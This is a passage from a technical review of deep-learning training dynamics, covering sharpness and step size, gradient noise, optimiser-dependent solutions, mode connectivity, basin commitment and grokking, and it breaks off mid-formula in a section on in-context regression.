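Some targets also take longer to learn because the network must combine several inputs before it can make any progress. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* measures this with the "leap". If each input is −1 or 1, the product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because no single input or pair gives any information about it. The sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because the network can add one input at a time. The paper's main conjecture is that with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d³ for the product and d² for the sum. For 100 inputs, d³ is a million and d² is ten thousand. The researchers proved a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks under extra assumptions. If two rules fitted the same data, a difference this large would give the rule with the smaller leap a large head start, whatever their volumes.

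### Large steps and sharp minima

The equations for staged learning assume very small steps. Larger steps also limit where training can end. In a direction with curvature h, the loss near a minimum is about hz²/2, where z is the distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent changes z to

(1 − ηh)z.

The distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With η = 0.1, h must be below 20. At a curvature of 25, each step multiplies z by −1.5, so the weights jump back and forth across the valley and land further from the minimum each time. Gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) is above 2/η.

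In practice, sharpness often rises during training until it is close to this limit, and training then continues in a barely stable state called the edge of stability. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rise also occurs in gradient descent on the whole dataset, so the noise in SGD is not its cause. Stability under SGD also depends on the data. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) analyses this stability for two-layer ReLU networks, using a measure that combines the geometry of the data with the similarity between the gradients of different examples.

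Many researchers have linked flat minima to good generalisation, reasoning that small errors in the weights matter less there. Laurent Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights, as with the ReLU units earlier, changes the sharpness but not the function. For example, if a network computes w₂w₁x, the target is x, and the inputs have an average square of 1, then every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 fits perfectly. The sharpness at each of these pairs is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Sharpness alone therefore cannot explain how well the function generalises.

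A common reply is to compare functions at their flattest weight settings. If the target is sx instead of x, the flattest solution has w₁ = w₂ = √s and a sharpness of 2s, so this minimum sharpness depends on the function. Xu and colleagues similarly separate the least sharpness that a problem requires from the extra sharpness that the training method adds. The local learning coefficient also avoids the objection, because smooth changes of coordinates leave it unchanged.

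The objection also doesn't affect the argument about step size, because stability depends on the actual weights. With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1). For any slope s above 10, even the flattest setting has a sharpness above the limit of 20, so gradient descent can't settle at any weights that implement that function.

### Does gradient noise favour flat minima?

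SGD's estimates of the slope tend to vary more from batch to batch in sharp valleys than in flat ones. The usual argument is that this noise pushes the weights out of sharp valleys more easily. Two results from 2026 suggest that this depends on the stage of training and on the data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Transient Learning Dynamics Drive Escape from Sharp Valleys in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained small networks on 1,000 handwritten digits. All runs began with the same weights and, in the settings compared, reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Smaller batches and higher learning rates produced solutions that were more varied, flatter and more accurate on unseen digits.

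To find out when the selection took place, the researchers copied one SGD run at various points and continued training each copy with gradient descent on the whole dataset. Without batch noise, each copy descends within the valley it is already in. Copies made after 20 steps ended in sharp valleys with high test loss, while later copies ended in flatter valleys with lower test loss. Nearly all movement between valleys happened before the training loss fell below 0.1. More noise kept SGD moving between valleys for longer, which gave it more time to reach flat regions.

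The rescaling objection applies to Yang and colleagues' measure of flatness, which used the ten largest curvatures. They also compared which test images each network misclassified, and rescaling cannot change those mistakes. This comparison confirmed that the copies from different moments early in training had learned different functions.

Xu and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a model that they could solve exactly, a deep linear network with noisy training targets. They started from earlier work showing that SGD with a small learning rate approximately minimises

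L(w) + (η/4) · (average squared size of the batch gradient).

Among solutions of equal loss, SGD therefore moves towards those where the batch gradients are smallest. These are the flattest solutions if the noise is equally strong in all outputs, but otherwise they can be much sharper. For example, suppose a two-layer network is trained to copy two independent inputs, each with variance 1, to two outputs. In the flattest solution, the curvatures in all directions add up to 8. The paper's formula predicts that SGD reaches this total when both outputs are equally noisy. The predicted total rises to 18.7 if the noise variance in one output is 100 times as large as in the other, and to about 146 if it is 10,000 times as large.

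Flatter solutions with the same loss exist in both cases, and SGD moves away from them. Switching to gradient descent on the whole dataset stopped the increase in sharpness. Experiments with ReLU networks, recurrent networks and transformers showed the same pattern, and more uneven noise led to sharper solutions.

The two results are compatible. In the digit experiment, the networks fitted every training image, so each image's gradient nearly disappeared, and the batch noise did too. This helps explain why the runs stayed where they were. In the solvable model, the network cannot fit the noise in the targets, so the batch gradients stay large enough to keep moving the weights along the set of best solutions. Large language models are probably closer to the solvable model in this respect, since no model can predict every next word of ordinary text with certainty. If so, batch noise could still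 affect which solution they reach late in training, but it would not necessarily lead them to flat ones.

### Different optimisers, different solutions

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers judge optimisers too much by their speed, even though the choice of optimiser also affects what kind of solution a network learns. The clearest evidence concerns Muon, a fast optimiser that DeepSeek used to train its language model DeepSeek-V4.

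Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix so that all the independent patterns in the update have the same strength. The weights that encode weak patterns in the data therefore grow as fast as those that encode strong ones. In a deep linear network trained with a simplified version of Muon, the weakest patterns are even fully learned first, because their weights have the least distance to grow. Training no longer moves from one saddle point to the next.

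In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) tested how the choice of optimiser affects which of two rival features a network uses. They added to each image of a handwritten digit one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, so that a network could use either the pixel or the handwriting. They then tested the networks on images whose pixel indicated a different digit. By the end of training, networks trained with SGD followed the handwriting more often, and those trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. SGD learns the strongest feature first, which helps only if that feature is the intended one. When the researchers made the pixel brighter, networks trained with SGD became worse than those trained with Muon at recognising digits without the pixel.

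In a second task, a linear network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, joined by a shared layer. Each kind of input represented the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, but the correct answer for a given number was always the same. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output, and both SGD and the simplified Muon fitted these perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave correct answers on the other 35, because it had learned one shared representation of the numbers. The network trained with the simplified Muon memorised the 14 pairings and did poorly on the rest. In a further experiment, a two-layer transformer generalised to unseen but related data when trained with SGD, but not when trained with the full version of Muon.

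Both optimisers in these comparisons had the same architecture, training data and loss, so the landscape was the same. A measure that depends only on the landscape, such as a solution's volume or degeneracy, could not have predicted both outcomes. A theory of which algorithm a network learns therefore has to include the optimiser. The tasks were small and artificial, though, so they do not show how often large models trained with Muon rely on the wrong feature.

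Other comparisons found that the solutions differed but did not identify the algorithms the networks had learned. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* compares SGD with a method that also uses curvature to choose its steps. The researchers trained four architectures on handwritten digits from 75 random starts per method and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss. The curvature-based method reached much lower training loss but generalised less well. Stopping each run at its lowest test loss made the test losses similar, but the curvature-based solutions were still further apart from one another in weight space than the SGD solutions were.

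In comparisons like these, a setting that only speeds up training can seem to change which solution the network reaches. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem by comparing runs at equal training loss. Most of the learning rate's effect then disappeared, but rescaling each weight's steps by its recent gradients, as the popular optimiser Adam does, still had an effect.

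### What the set-up fixes and what varies between runs

In the two-feature example, training never erased part of the starting weights. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how long image networks retain such traces. They trained a nine-layer network on small photographs, using 25 scales for the random starting weights and ten seeds per scale. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, training accuracy was above 99.5 per cent at every scale, but average test accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data made almost no difference.

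Other training methods removed most or all of the gap. The table gives results for batches of 128 images.

| Training method | Gap between best and worst scale (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned SGD with momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images | 0.0 |

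Das and colleagues explain the pattern by adding up the influences that erase the effect of the initial weights. The total for the noise and finite steps of SGD is the sum of η² over all steps, divided by the batch size. The total for a penalty of strength c on large weights is c times the sum of η. The two-feature model shows why the penalty works. The data never change the weights' component in the direction (2, −1), but the penalty multiplies it by 1 − ηc at every step. With η and c both at 0.01, the component shrinks by about 63 per cent every 10,000 steps. The number of passes through the data is a poor measure of how much has been erased, because many tiny steps can fit the data while leaving most of the initial weights' effect in place.

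These results are averages over seeds, so a gap of zero means that the scale of the starting weights no longer affects average accuracy. Different seeds may still produce different functions. The order of the data can also lead runs with the same starting weights to learn different functions. Yang and colleagues' digit networks all had the same starting weights, but in some pairs, only 62.5 per cent of the test images that either network misclassified were misclassified by both.

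Some differences between training runs don't affect behaviour. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) analyse a network of units that square their inputs. Its perfect solutions form a continuous family, and training reaches the one closest to the random starting weights. All of these solutions compute the same function, so the seed changes the weights but not the outputs.

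The training set-up thus determines which patterns grow fastest, how sharp a minimum training can settle in, and how quickly the influence of the initial weights fades. Runs differ because of what remains of that random initialization and which valleys SGD happens to enter before it settles. The seed matters most when competing features grow at similar rates and the training method does little to erase the influence of the initial weights. When one feature grows much faster than the others from very small initial weights, as in the squared model, nearly every seed should give the same result.

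Turning this into exact odds is difficult even for very small networks. Levine reduces the CoinRun game to one dimension, with the coin always at the right-hand end during training, and asks how likely a network is to learn "move right" instead of "go to the coin". If the agent's decision rule is linear, the answer depends on how the game is encoded as numbers. The starting weights don't affect it because the loss, unlike the squared error in the two-feature example, keeps falling as the weights grow, so they grow without limit and their starting values become negligible. For a network with two hidden units, calculating the probability is an open problem.

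## Basins, barriers and the point at which a run commits

Two training runs that end with equal loss may have settled in the same basin of the landscape or in different ones. Researchers can't see this directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so they mix the two networks' weights and check whether the mixtures still perform well.

### Testing for a shared basin

Let w_A and w_B be the weights of two trained networks. The straight line between them consists of the mixtures

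w(α) = (1 − α)w_A + αw_B,

with α running from 0 to 1. The barrier height is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the same mixture of the two endpoint losses:

B = max over α of [L(w(α)) − (1 − α)L(w_A) − αL(w_B)].

If B is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, and most researchers count them as sharing a basin. The cut-off varies. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) measure classification error instead of loss and accept a rise of less than 2 percentage points.

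A loss barrier can separate two networks that compute exactly the same function. For example, the network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 1) perfectly fits three training examples with inputs 0, 1 and 2 and targets 0, 2 and 1, and so does a copy with its two hidden units swapped. Averaging the two networks' parameters gives both hidden units an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −0.5 and an outgoing weight of −0.5, so the averaged network computes −ReLU(x − 0.5). It returns −0.5 instead of 2 at x = 1, and −1.5 instead of 1 at x = 2, for a mean squared error of 4.17 over the three examples. The original networks both have zero loss, so the barrier height is also 4.17.

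Barrier height can also miss a ridge. Suppose the loss at five equally spaced points on the line is 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. The loss never exceeds the endpoints' 0.5, so B is zero, but there is a ridge between the second and fourth points. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the convexity gap, the largest barrier height on any part of the line, which is 0.15 in this example.

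### Curved paths and reordered units

The straight line between two independently trained networks usually crosses a high loss barrier, but since 2018 researchers have known that simple curves of nearly constant loss can join such networks. The two-weight network w₂w₁x, with target x, shows how. The weights (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both fit perfectly. Their midpoint, (2.5, 0.625), multiplies the input by about 1.56 instead of 1, but the curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins them with zero loss throughout. In a large network, researchers find such a curve by placing a third weight setting between the endpoints and training it until the path bends around the barrier.

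A curved low-loss path between two networks does not show that they learned the same algorithm. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) note in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* that, with enough spare capacity, such a path exists even between networks that rely on completely different features. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) use straight lines in *The Butterfly Effect*, partly because curves may connect most or all minima.

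The straight-line test has the opposite fault. In the tiny network, the barrier came entirely from the order of the hidden units. Guerrero Peña, Dubail and colleagues (2022), in *Re-basin via implicit Sinkhorn differentiation*, write the general reordering of a layer σ(Wz + b) as

σ(PWQᵀz + Pb),

where P reorders the layer's own units and Q is the reordering already applied to the layer before. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that, after the right reordering, networks that SGD finds from different random starts have almost no barrier between them. The number of orderings is far too large to search, so alignment algorithms pair up units with similar weights or similar responses to data.

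The conjecture has held in some settings. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best-known alignment method at first worked only for networks 16 to 32 times wider than the usual design and with one kind of normalisation. Later work extended it to other kinds of normalisation. In the paper's experiments on an image network, barriers remained large after reordering at both the standard width and twice that width.

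Aligning two transformers takes more than reordering their units. Besides the interchangeable matrices inside attention, transformers have a main channel between layers whose contents can rotate without changing the output, as long as the surrounding weights rotate to match. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained the alignment itself to reduce the loss of networks made by mixing the two sets of weights. The table gives the barrier heights.

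| Alignment | Image transformer, CIFAR-10 | Image transformer, CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2-style language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Trained, main channel only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, main channel rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Alignment doesn't change the function each network computes, so a barrier that disappears after alignment is not evidence that the networks behave differently. If a barrier remains, the search may only have missed a better alignment. The remaining barrier of 0.41 for the language models, measured on a single pair, could come from a difference in behaviour or from a missed alignment.

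### Clusters of fine-tuned BERT models

Juneja and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that separate basins can correspond to different rules. They used the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had trained, whose scores on the HANS sentences varied widely. For each pair of copies, they measured the loss of mixtures at steps of one tenth on 512 ordinary examples from MNLI. They then gave the convexity gaps to a clustering algorithm, which divided the copies into groups of 88 and 12 without using any HANS data.

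On HANS word-overlap pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first, the larger cluster averaged 30.1 per cent accuracy and the smaller one 9.6 per cent. On ordinary MNLI examples, the averages were 84.4 and 83.9 per cent.

The copies in the larger cluster also used a shortcut. They tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete phrase within it, so they would treat "If the dog barked, the cat ran" as implying "The dog barked". This mistake requires some grasp of syntax, whereas the copies in the smaller cluster behaved as if a sentence were an unordered set of words. The basins therefore separated two imperfect strategies, and even the better cluster did worse than guessing on the word-overlap pairs.

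Juneja and colleagues also measured sharpness, the largest rise in loss within a small box around each copy's weights, but it was a poor predictor of accuracy on HANS. A copy's position relative to the two clusters predicted accuracy much better, even when they computed the clusters from the training loss alone. Barrier height was more weakly correlated with accuracy on the word-overlap pairs (−0.49) than the convexity gap was (−0.65 or stronger).

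They found similar clusters on a second task, judging whether two Quora questions have the same meaning. For this task, they also compared the copies at several stages of fine-tuning. Some copies near the edge of the word-overlap cluster drifted towards the larger cluster, but those near the centre of the word-overlap cluster moved further in. More training would probably not have moved these central copies to the larger cluster.

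Several other findings weaken the link between basins and rules. The smaller cluster was also slightly worse on ordinary examples, and on the Quora task, scores on ordinary examples separated the clusters more cleanly than scores on the word-order test, so basin membership may partly reflect general quality. Grouping the copies by the plain distance between their weights also produced strong clusters that predicted HANS accuracy, so measuring barriers may add little beyond measuring distance. An alignment algorithm found no useful reordering of units, but it did not cover the rotations that Theus and colleagues later used. Such rotations seem less likely here because all the copies started from the same pretrained weights.

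The clusters also do not always appear. Copies of RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, had barriers of similar size but did not form clear groups. Training BERT's new classifier alone before fine-tuning the whole network removed most of the clustering. On a third task, which tested grammar, only one of 48 copies was outside the main basin, and it generalised better than all the others.

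### Networks that use different features

Lubana and colleagues proposed a more general connection in the same year. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both networks' losses unaffected. For example, a network that recognises objects by shape is dissimilar to one that relies on the background, because changing the background affects only the second network's loss.

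To train networks that clearly relied on different features, researchers added a small box to photographs, with its position indicating the correct label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes relied on the object. The researchers could join the two kinds of network by a curved path of low loss but not by a straight one, even after reordering units. They conjectured that if no straight low-loss path joins two networks, after allowing for symmetries, the networks must be mechanistically dissimilar. They showed this only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data, and supported it with experiments on larger networks. Because the two kinds of network had different training data, the experiment does not show that changing the random seed alone would produce such a difference.

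The researchers also tried to remove the reliance on boxes by fine-tuning on clean images. With low learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their originals and kept using the box. One network had originally been trained on images of which 60 per cent contained boxes. After fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images, it still gave the label that the box indicated 90.1 per cent of the time when the researchers replaced the picture behind it. A method that created a barrier between the old and new weights reduced this to 8.75 per cent, about the level of guessing. But the method also trained the network to represent images the same way with and without boxes, and both parts were necessary, so the barrier alone does not explain the improvement.

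### Barriers without differences, and differences without barriers

A barrier between two networks may not mean that they learned different algorithms. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained 50 small transformers with different seeds to sort elliptic curves, a type of equation from number theory, into two classes. Every pair of networks agreed on more than 98.8 per cent of the test curves, and all 50 networks concentrated their attention on inputs at prime-numbered positions. Yet none of the 1,225 pairs was linearly connected. At the worst point on the line between each pair, the interpolated network misclassified between 18 and 89 per cent of the curves, with an average of 56 per cent. Konda did not align the networks before interpolating between them and expects symmetries to account for the barriers. The networks might still disagree on unfamiliar curves,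 but the barriers are not evidence that they would.

The reverse error is also possible, and Lubana and colleagues do not rule it out. In the two-feature model with output w₁ + 2w₂, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) rely on different features and disagree on out-of-distribution inputs. Yet every point on the straight line between them has zero training loss, so they share a basin by any of the tests above.

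Large networks can also differ within a basin. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes experiments from 2022 in which many copies branched from one partly trained network. When the copies branched late enough, random mixtures of all the final networks almost always had lower loss than the networks themselves. But the networks got different training examples right, and the share that all of them classified correctly was well below their average accuracy. This measure exaggerates the difference between any two networks, because the share falls as more networks are compared, but the networks had clearly not all learned the same function. *Flat oceans* (2026) similarly finds that outputs can vary noticeably along a line on which loss and classification error stay low.

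Later work by Yunis suggests that linearly connected networks share a few of the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, while networks that branched from different early runs share neither these patterns nor a basin. This similarity in weights does not guarantee that connected networks use the same rule on new inputs.

### When the choice is made

If runs end in different basins, there must be a time when they separate. Frankle and colleagues look for it as follows:

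1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and train both to the end, with different data orders and different random alterations of the images.
3. Mix the final weights and find the largest rise in error above the average of the two copies.
4. Repeat for other values of k, and note when the rise falls below 2 percentage points.

| Network | Training images | Share of training after which copies stay connected |
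|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs | 20% |

Except for LeNet, copies that separated at the very start ended so far apart that the worst mixtures did no better than random guessing. Copies that separate later have less time to drift apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on the small photographs and gave every copy a full-length training run. The results did not change. However, the figures in the table are based on test error. When measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the points they tried.

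Fort and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used the same branching method to study what else changes during this period. The first two or three passes through the data determined which basin their image networks ended in. The effect of a small weight update on the network's outputs also changed fastest during these passes. These results are consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that movement between valleys ends early.

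The basin a run ends up in does not fully determine the function it learns. Fort and colleagues found that the error barrier between copies of a network vanished if they separated after the first few passes through the data, but the later they separated after that, the more similar their predictions were. Training within a basin therefore still affects individual outputs. A run can also change its algorithm long after the early period, as happens in grokking.

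In both sets of experiments, the copies received different data for the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues removed this source of randomness. They copied a network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a large barrier between two ResNet-20 networks by the end. The same small changes had much less effect just 0.5 per cent of the way through training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10 per cent of the scale of the starting weights, still produced a barrier.

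Wider, shallower networks and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start made training less sensitive, but no combination tested removed the effect. Weight decay made training more sensitive. Das and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights erases the influence of the initial weights, but they measured average accuracy, not which basin each run reached, so the two findings are compatible.

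Reordering units did not lower the barriers in these experiments. Kwok and colleagues take this, together with differences in the networks' internal representations, as evidence that small disturbances lead to real differences in function. That inference calls for caution, because Konda's networks made almost identical predictions despite large barriers between them. Settling the question would require testing the disturbed copies on inputs where two known rules disagree, as with the bracket strings.

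Pretrained networks are far less sensitive than those with random starting weights, but more pretraining does not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, and the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the language tasks. Longer pretraining also made OLMo, a more modern language model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. Fine-tuned RoBERTa models did not form separate clusters, which had suggested that longer pretraining might make fine-tuning more uniform. That finding is compatible with these results, because RoBERTa's barriers were still about as large as BERT's.

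If one weight can determine which basin a run ends in, then a theory based on the volume or degeneracy of the final solutions can at best predict the odds across many runs. Early commitment might reduce the compute needed to estimate those odds. If researchers could recognise a run's eventual rule after 3 per cent of training, 100 partial runs would take no more compute than three complete ones.

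Frankle and colleagues' test cannot be used this way because it requires training both copies to the end. The trapped BERT runs are more promising, since a copy's position among the clusters partway through fine-tuning gave some indication of where it would finish. But that evidence comes from one task with two main clusters, and the researchers had special test sentences that showed what each cluster had learned.

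## Changes of algorithm within a single run

A network can change how it computes its answers long after it has fitted its training data. In grokking, the best-known example, a network reaches perfect training accuracy early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Anyone who stopped training before the improvement would conclude that the network could only memorise. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, first reported grokking in networks learning small tasks such as modular arithmetic, and found that smaller training sets required more training before the improvement.

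### Grokking in modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its test accuracy stayed low for around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set) before rising to nearly 100 per cent.

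The finished network adds by rotating points around circles, as in the Clock procedure, and uses five frequencies. Knowing these frequencies let the researchers measure how far the general circuit had developed at each earlier point in training. The "restricted loss" uses only the parts of the output that depend on the five frequencies, so it falls as the general circuit becomes accurate. The "excluded loss" is measured on the training pairs with those parts removed, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

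| Epochs | Phase | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss falls, and the network does not yet use the five frequencies |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, but training and test loss stay flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | The weights shrink sharply and test loss drops |

The general circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs while the ordinary losses did not change. Test accuracy jumped only when the network shed its memorised answers. The measures that revealed the circuit's growth could not have given advance warning of this jump, because researchers had to understand the final algorithm before they could define them.

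### Circuit efficiency

Memorising already gives perfect training accuracy, so it is not obvious why the network should switch. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the reason is weight decay. In their account, training minimises

cross-entropy + (α/2) · ‖w‖²,

where cross-entropy is the loss on the training examples, ‖w‖ is the weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) and α sets the strength of the decay. Larger scores for the correct answers reduce the cross-entropy but require larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores with a small weight norm. Grokking occurs if a memorising and a generalising circuit both fit the training data, and the generalising one is more efficient but slower to learn.

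In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies both the output and the sum of squared weights by c², so the weight decay penalty on a circuit is proportional to the circuit's output. Suppose each unit of output requires 9 units of squared norm in the memorising circuit and 4 in the generalising one. An output of 10 then requires a squared norm of 90 if the memorising circuit produces all of it, 65 if the two circuits contribute equally, and 40 if the generalising circuit produces all of it. The training predictions are the same in all three cases, so weight decay favours the last.

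Efficiency also depends on the amount of data. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, while a generalising circuit already handles it. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size, below which memorising is more efficient. The strength of weight decay should not affect this size, because it scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor.

The researchers tested the reasoning on addition modulo 113. Networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed a larger norm to produce the same scores as the dataset grew, while networks that used almost only the general circuit did not. The researchers then continued training networks that had learned the task perfectly, but on a subset of the data. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero, and the threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay they tried. This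 "ungrokking" is strong evidence for the theory, because the networks abandoned a correct algorithm that still fitted every remaining example.

Near the critical size, both circuits might also contribute to the network's output. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples ended with only partial test accuracy after a delayed rise. Efficiency varied considerably between seeds, so the seed can affect which circuit dominates near the critical size. The variation may arise because networks that use different frequencies need different amounts of weight.

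The main weakness of this account is that grokking can occur without weight decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked without it while their weight norm kept rising. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), however, the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs that showed a delay, as the theory would suggest. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that the implicit bias of gradient descent can play the same role as weight decay.

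Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested the norm's role by holding it fixed throughout training. Networks grokked at every norm within 15 per cent of the usual value, but raising the norm by 10 per cent roughly doubled the time they took. In these networks, the norm had more effect on when they generalised than on whether they did. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use to rescale their internal signals, changed this effect.

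### Crossing a barrier or drifting along a valley

Another explanation is that memorising and generalising solutions lie in separate basins, and that noise eventually carries the network from one to the other. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) demonstrates such an escape in deep linear networks. Training and test error both level off while a network has learned only one of two patterns, then fall abruptly when it escapes. But these networks cannot memorise their training examples, so the experiment does not show how a memorising network would change. Batch noise also cannot explain the grokking that Nanda and colleagues observed, because they computed every gradient on the whole training set.

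Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that delayed generalisation can occur even in linear regression with weight decay, where the loss has only one basin. In the earlier model with two features, for example, a learning rate of 0.01 shrinks the training error by 5 per cent per step, so it is almost gone after 100 steps. The weight penalty takes about 10,000 steps to remove most of the weight component that the data do not constrain. If that component spoils predictions on new inputs, those predictions improve long after the training error has almost vanished.

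A LessWrong post, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms*, draws a broader conclusion from the work on modular addition. Gradient descent can improve two algorithms at once, so a network that appears to be in the memorising basin may already be building the general circuit. The author warns that giving a desirable algorithm a wide basin might therefore not stop a different algorithm with lower loss from developing. The post dates the start of the general circuit to roughly the beginning of training. This is too early, because the network did not use the final frequencies for the first 1,400 epochs. The error does not affect the objection, which depends only on the circuit's long hidden growth after that.

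One commenter replied that every new piece of circuitry moves the network into a new basin, so all points in a basin still share an algorithm. On this view, the link between basins and algorithms is true by definition, but basins are much less useful for prediction, because the training loss stays flat while the circuit forms and so can't be used to find their boundaries.

The efficiency calculation allows both pictures. With two layers, the penalty falls steadily from 90 to 40 as the score moves to the generalising circuit. With three layers, a circuit's penalty grows as the 2/3 power of its output, so for the same two circuits the total penalty first rises from 41.8 to 43.0 and then falls to 18.6. This barrier peaks when the generalising circuit supplies about 8 per cent of the score. In this simplified model, if hidden growth has already taken the circuit past that share, the network can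 keep lowering the penalty without crossing a barrier.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, looked for the point at which a run becomes committed to a particular general solution. At many moments before the network generalised, they briefly raised or lowered weight decay, then restored it and continued training. They followed 239,260 such branches from 70 runs on three tasks.

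In one of Lin and Wang's example runs, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95 per cent test accuracy at around epoch 9,600. Changes made before about epoch 5,000 had no consistent effect on when the network generalised, and they often led to networks separated from the undisturbed one by a loss barrier. After about epoch 5,500, raising weight decay reliably made generalisation happen earlier and lowering it delayed generalisation, while the barriers almost disappeared. The network therefore seems to have settled on a general solution about halfway through the delay, when test accuracy was still at chance. Lin and Wang interpret the later period as slow drift along a valley. They measured barriers between pairs of networks that had both generalised, so their results do not show whether the memorising and generalising weights shared a basin.

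### Degeneracy during grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats grokking as a move from a memorising basin to a generalising basin that has a lower local learning coefficient (λ) and greater posterior probability. The theory ranks the basins but does not predict when training will move between them.

The researchers trained two-layer networks of units that square their inputs on addition modulo 53, and estimated λ from the training data alone. Averaged over 100 seeds, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out pairs climbed, while training accuracy hardly changed. The sum of the curvatures in all directions followed a similar path until generalisation was complete, then rose again while λ kept falling before levelling off. Curvature alone would therefore have suggested that the solution was becoming less flat, even as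 its degeneracy increased.

The measurements support this account better than the paper's formulas do. For K hidden units and modulus p, the formulas give a λ of at most pK/2 for memorising and a typical value of K(3p − 1)/2 for generalising. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are 27,136 and 80,896, whereas the account predicts a higher λ for memorising. The memorising formula assumes that the hidden weights are frozen, so the two values are not directly comparable. We would also expect λ to fall if one circuit gradually replaced the other, so the measured fall does not show that the network crossed a barrier.

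### General solutions that disappear

During training, a network can also switch from a general solution to a narrower one. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of 16 examples, each a pair (x, y). Every y in a sequence was t·x plus noise, where t, the sequence's task, was a hidden list of eight numbers. The training sequences used a fixed set of M tasks.

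One way to predict y is to memorise the M tasks and average them, giving task m a weight proportional to

exp(−Eₘ / 2σ²),

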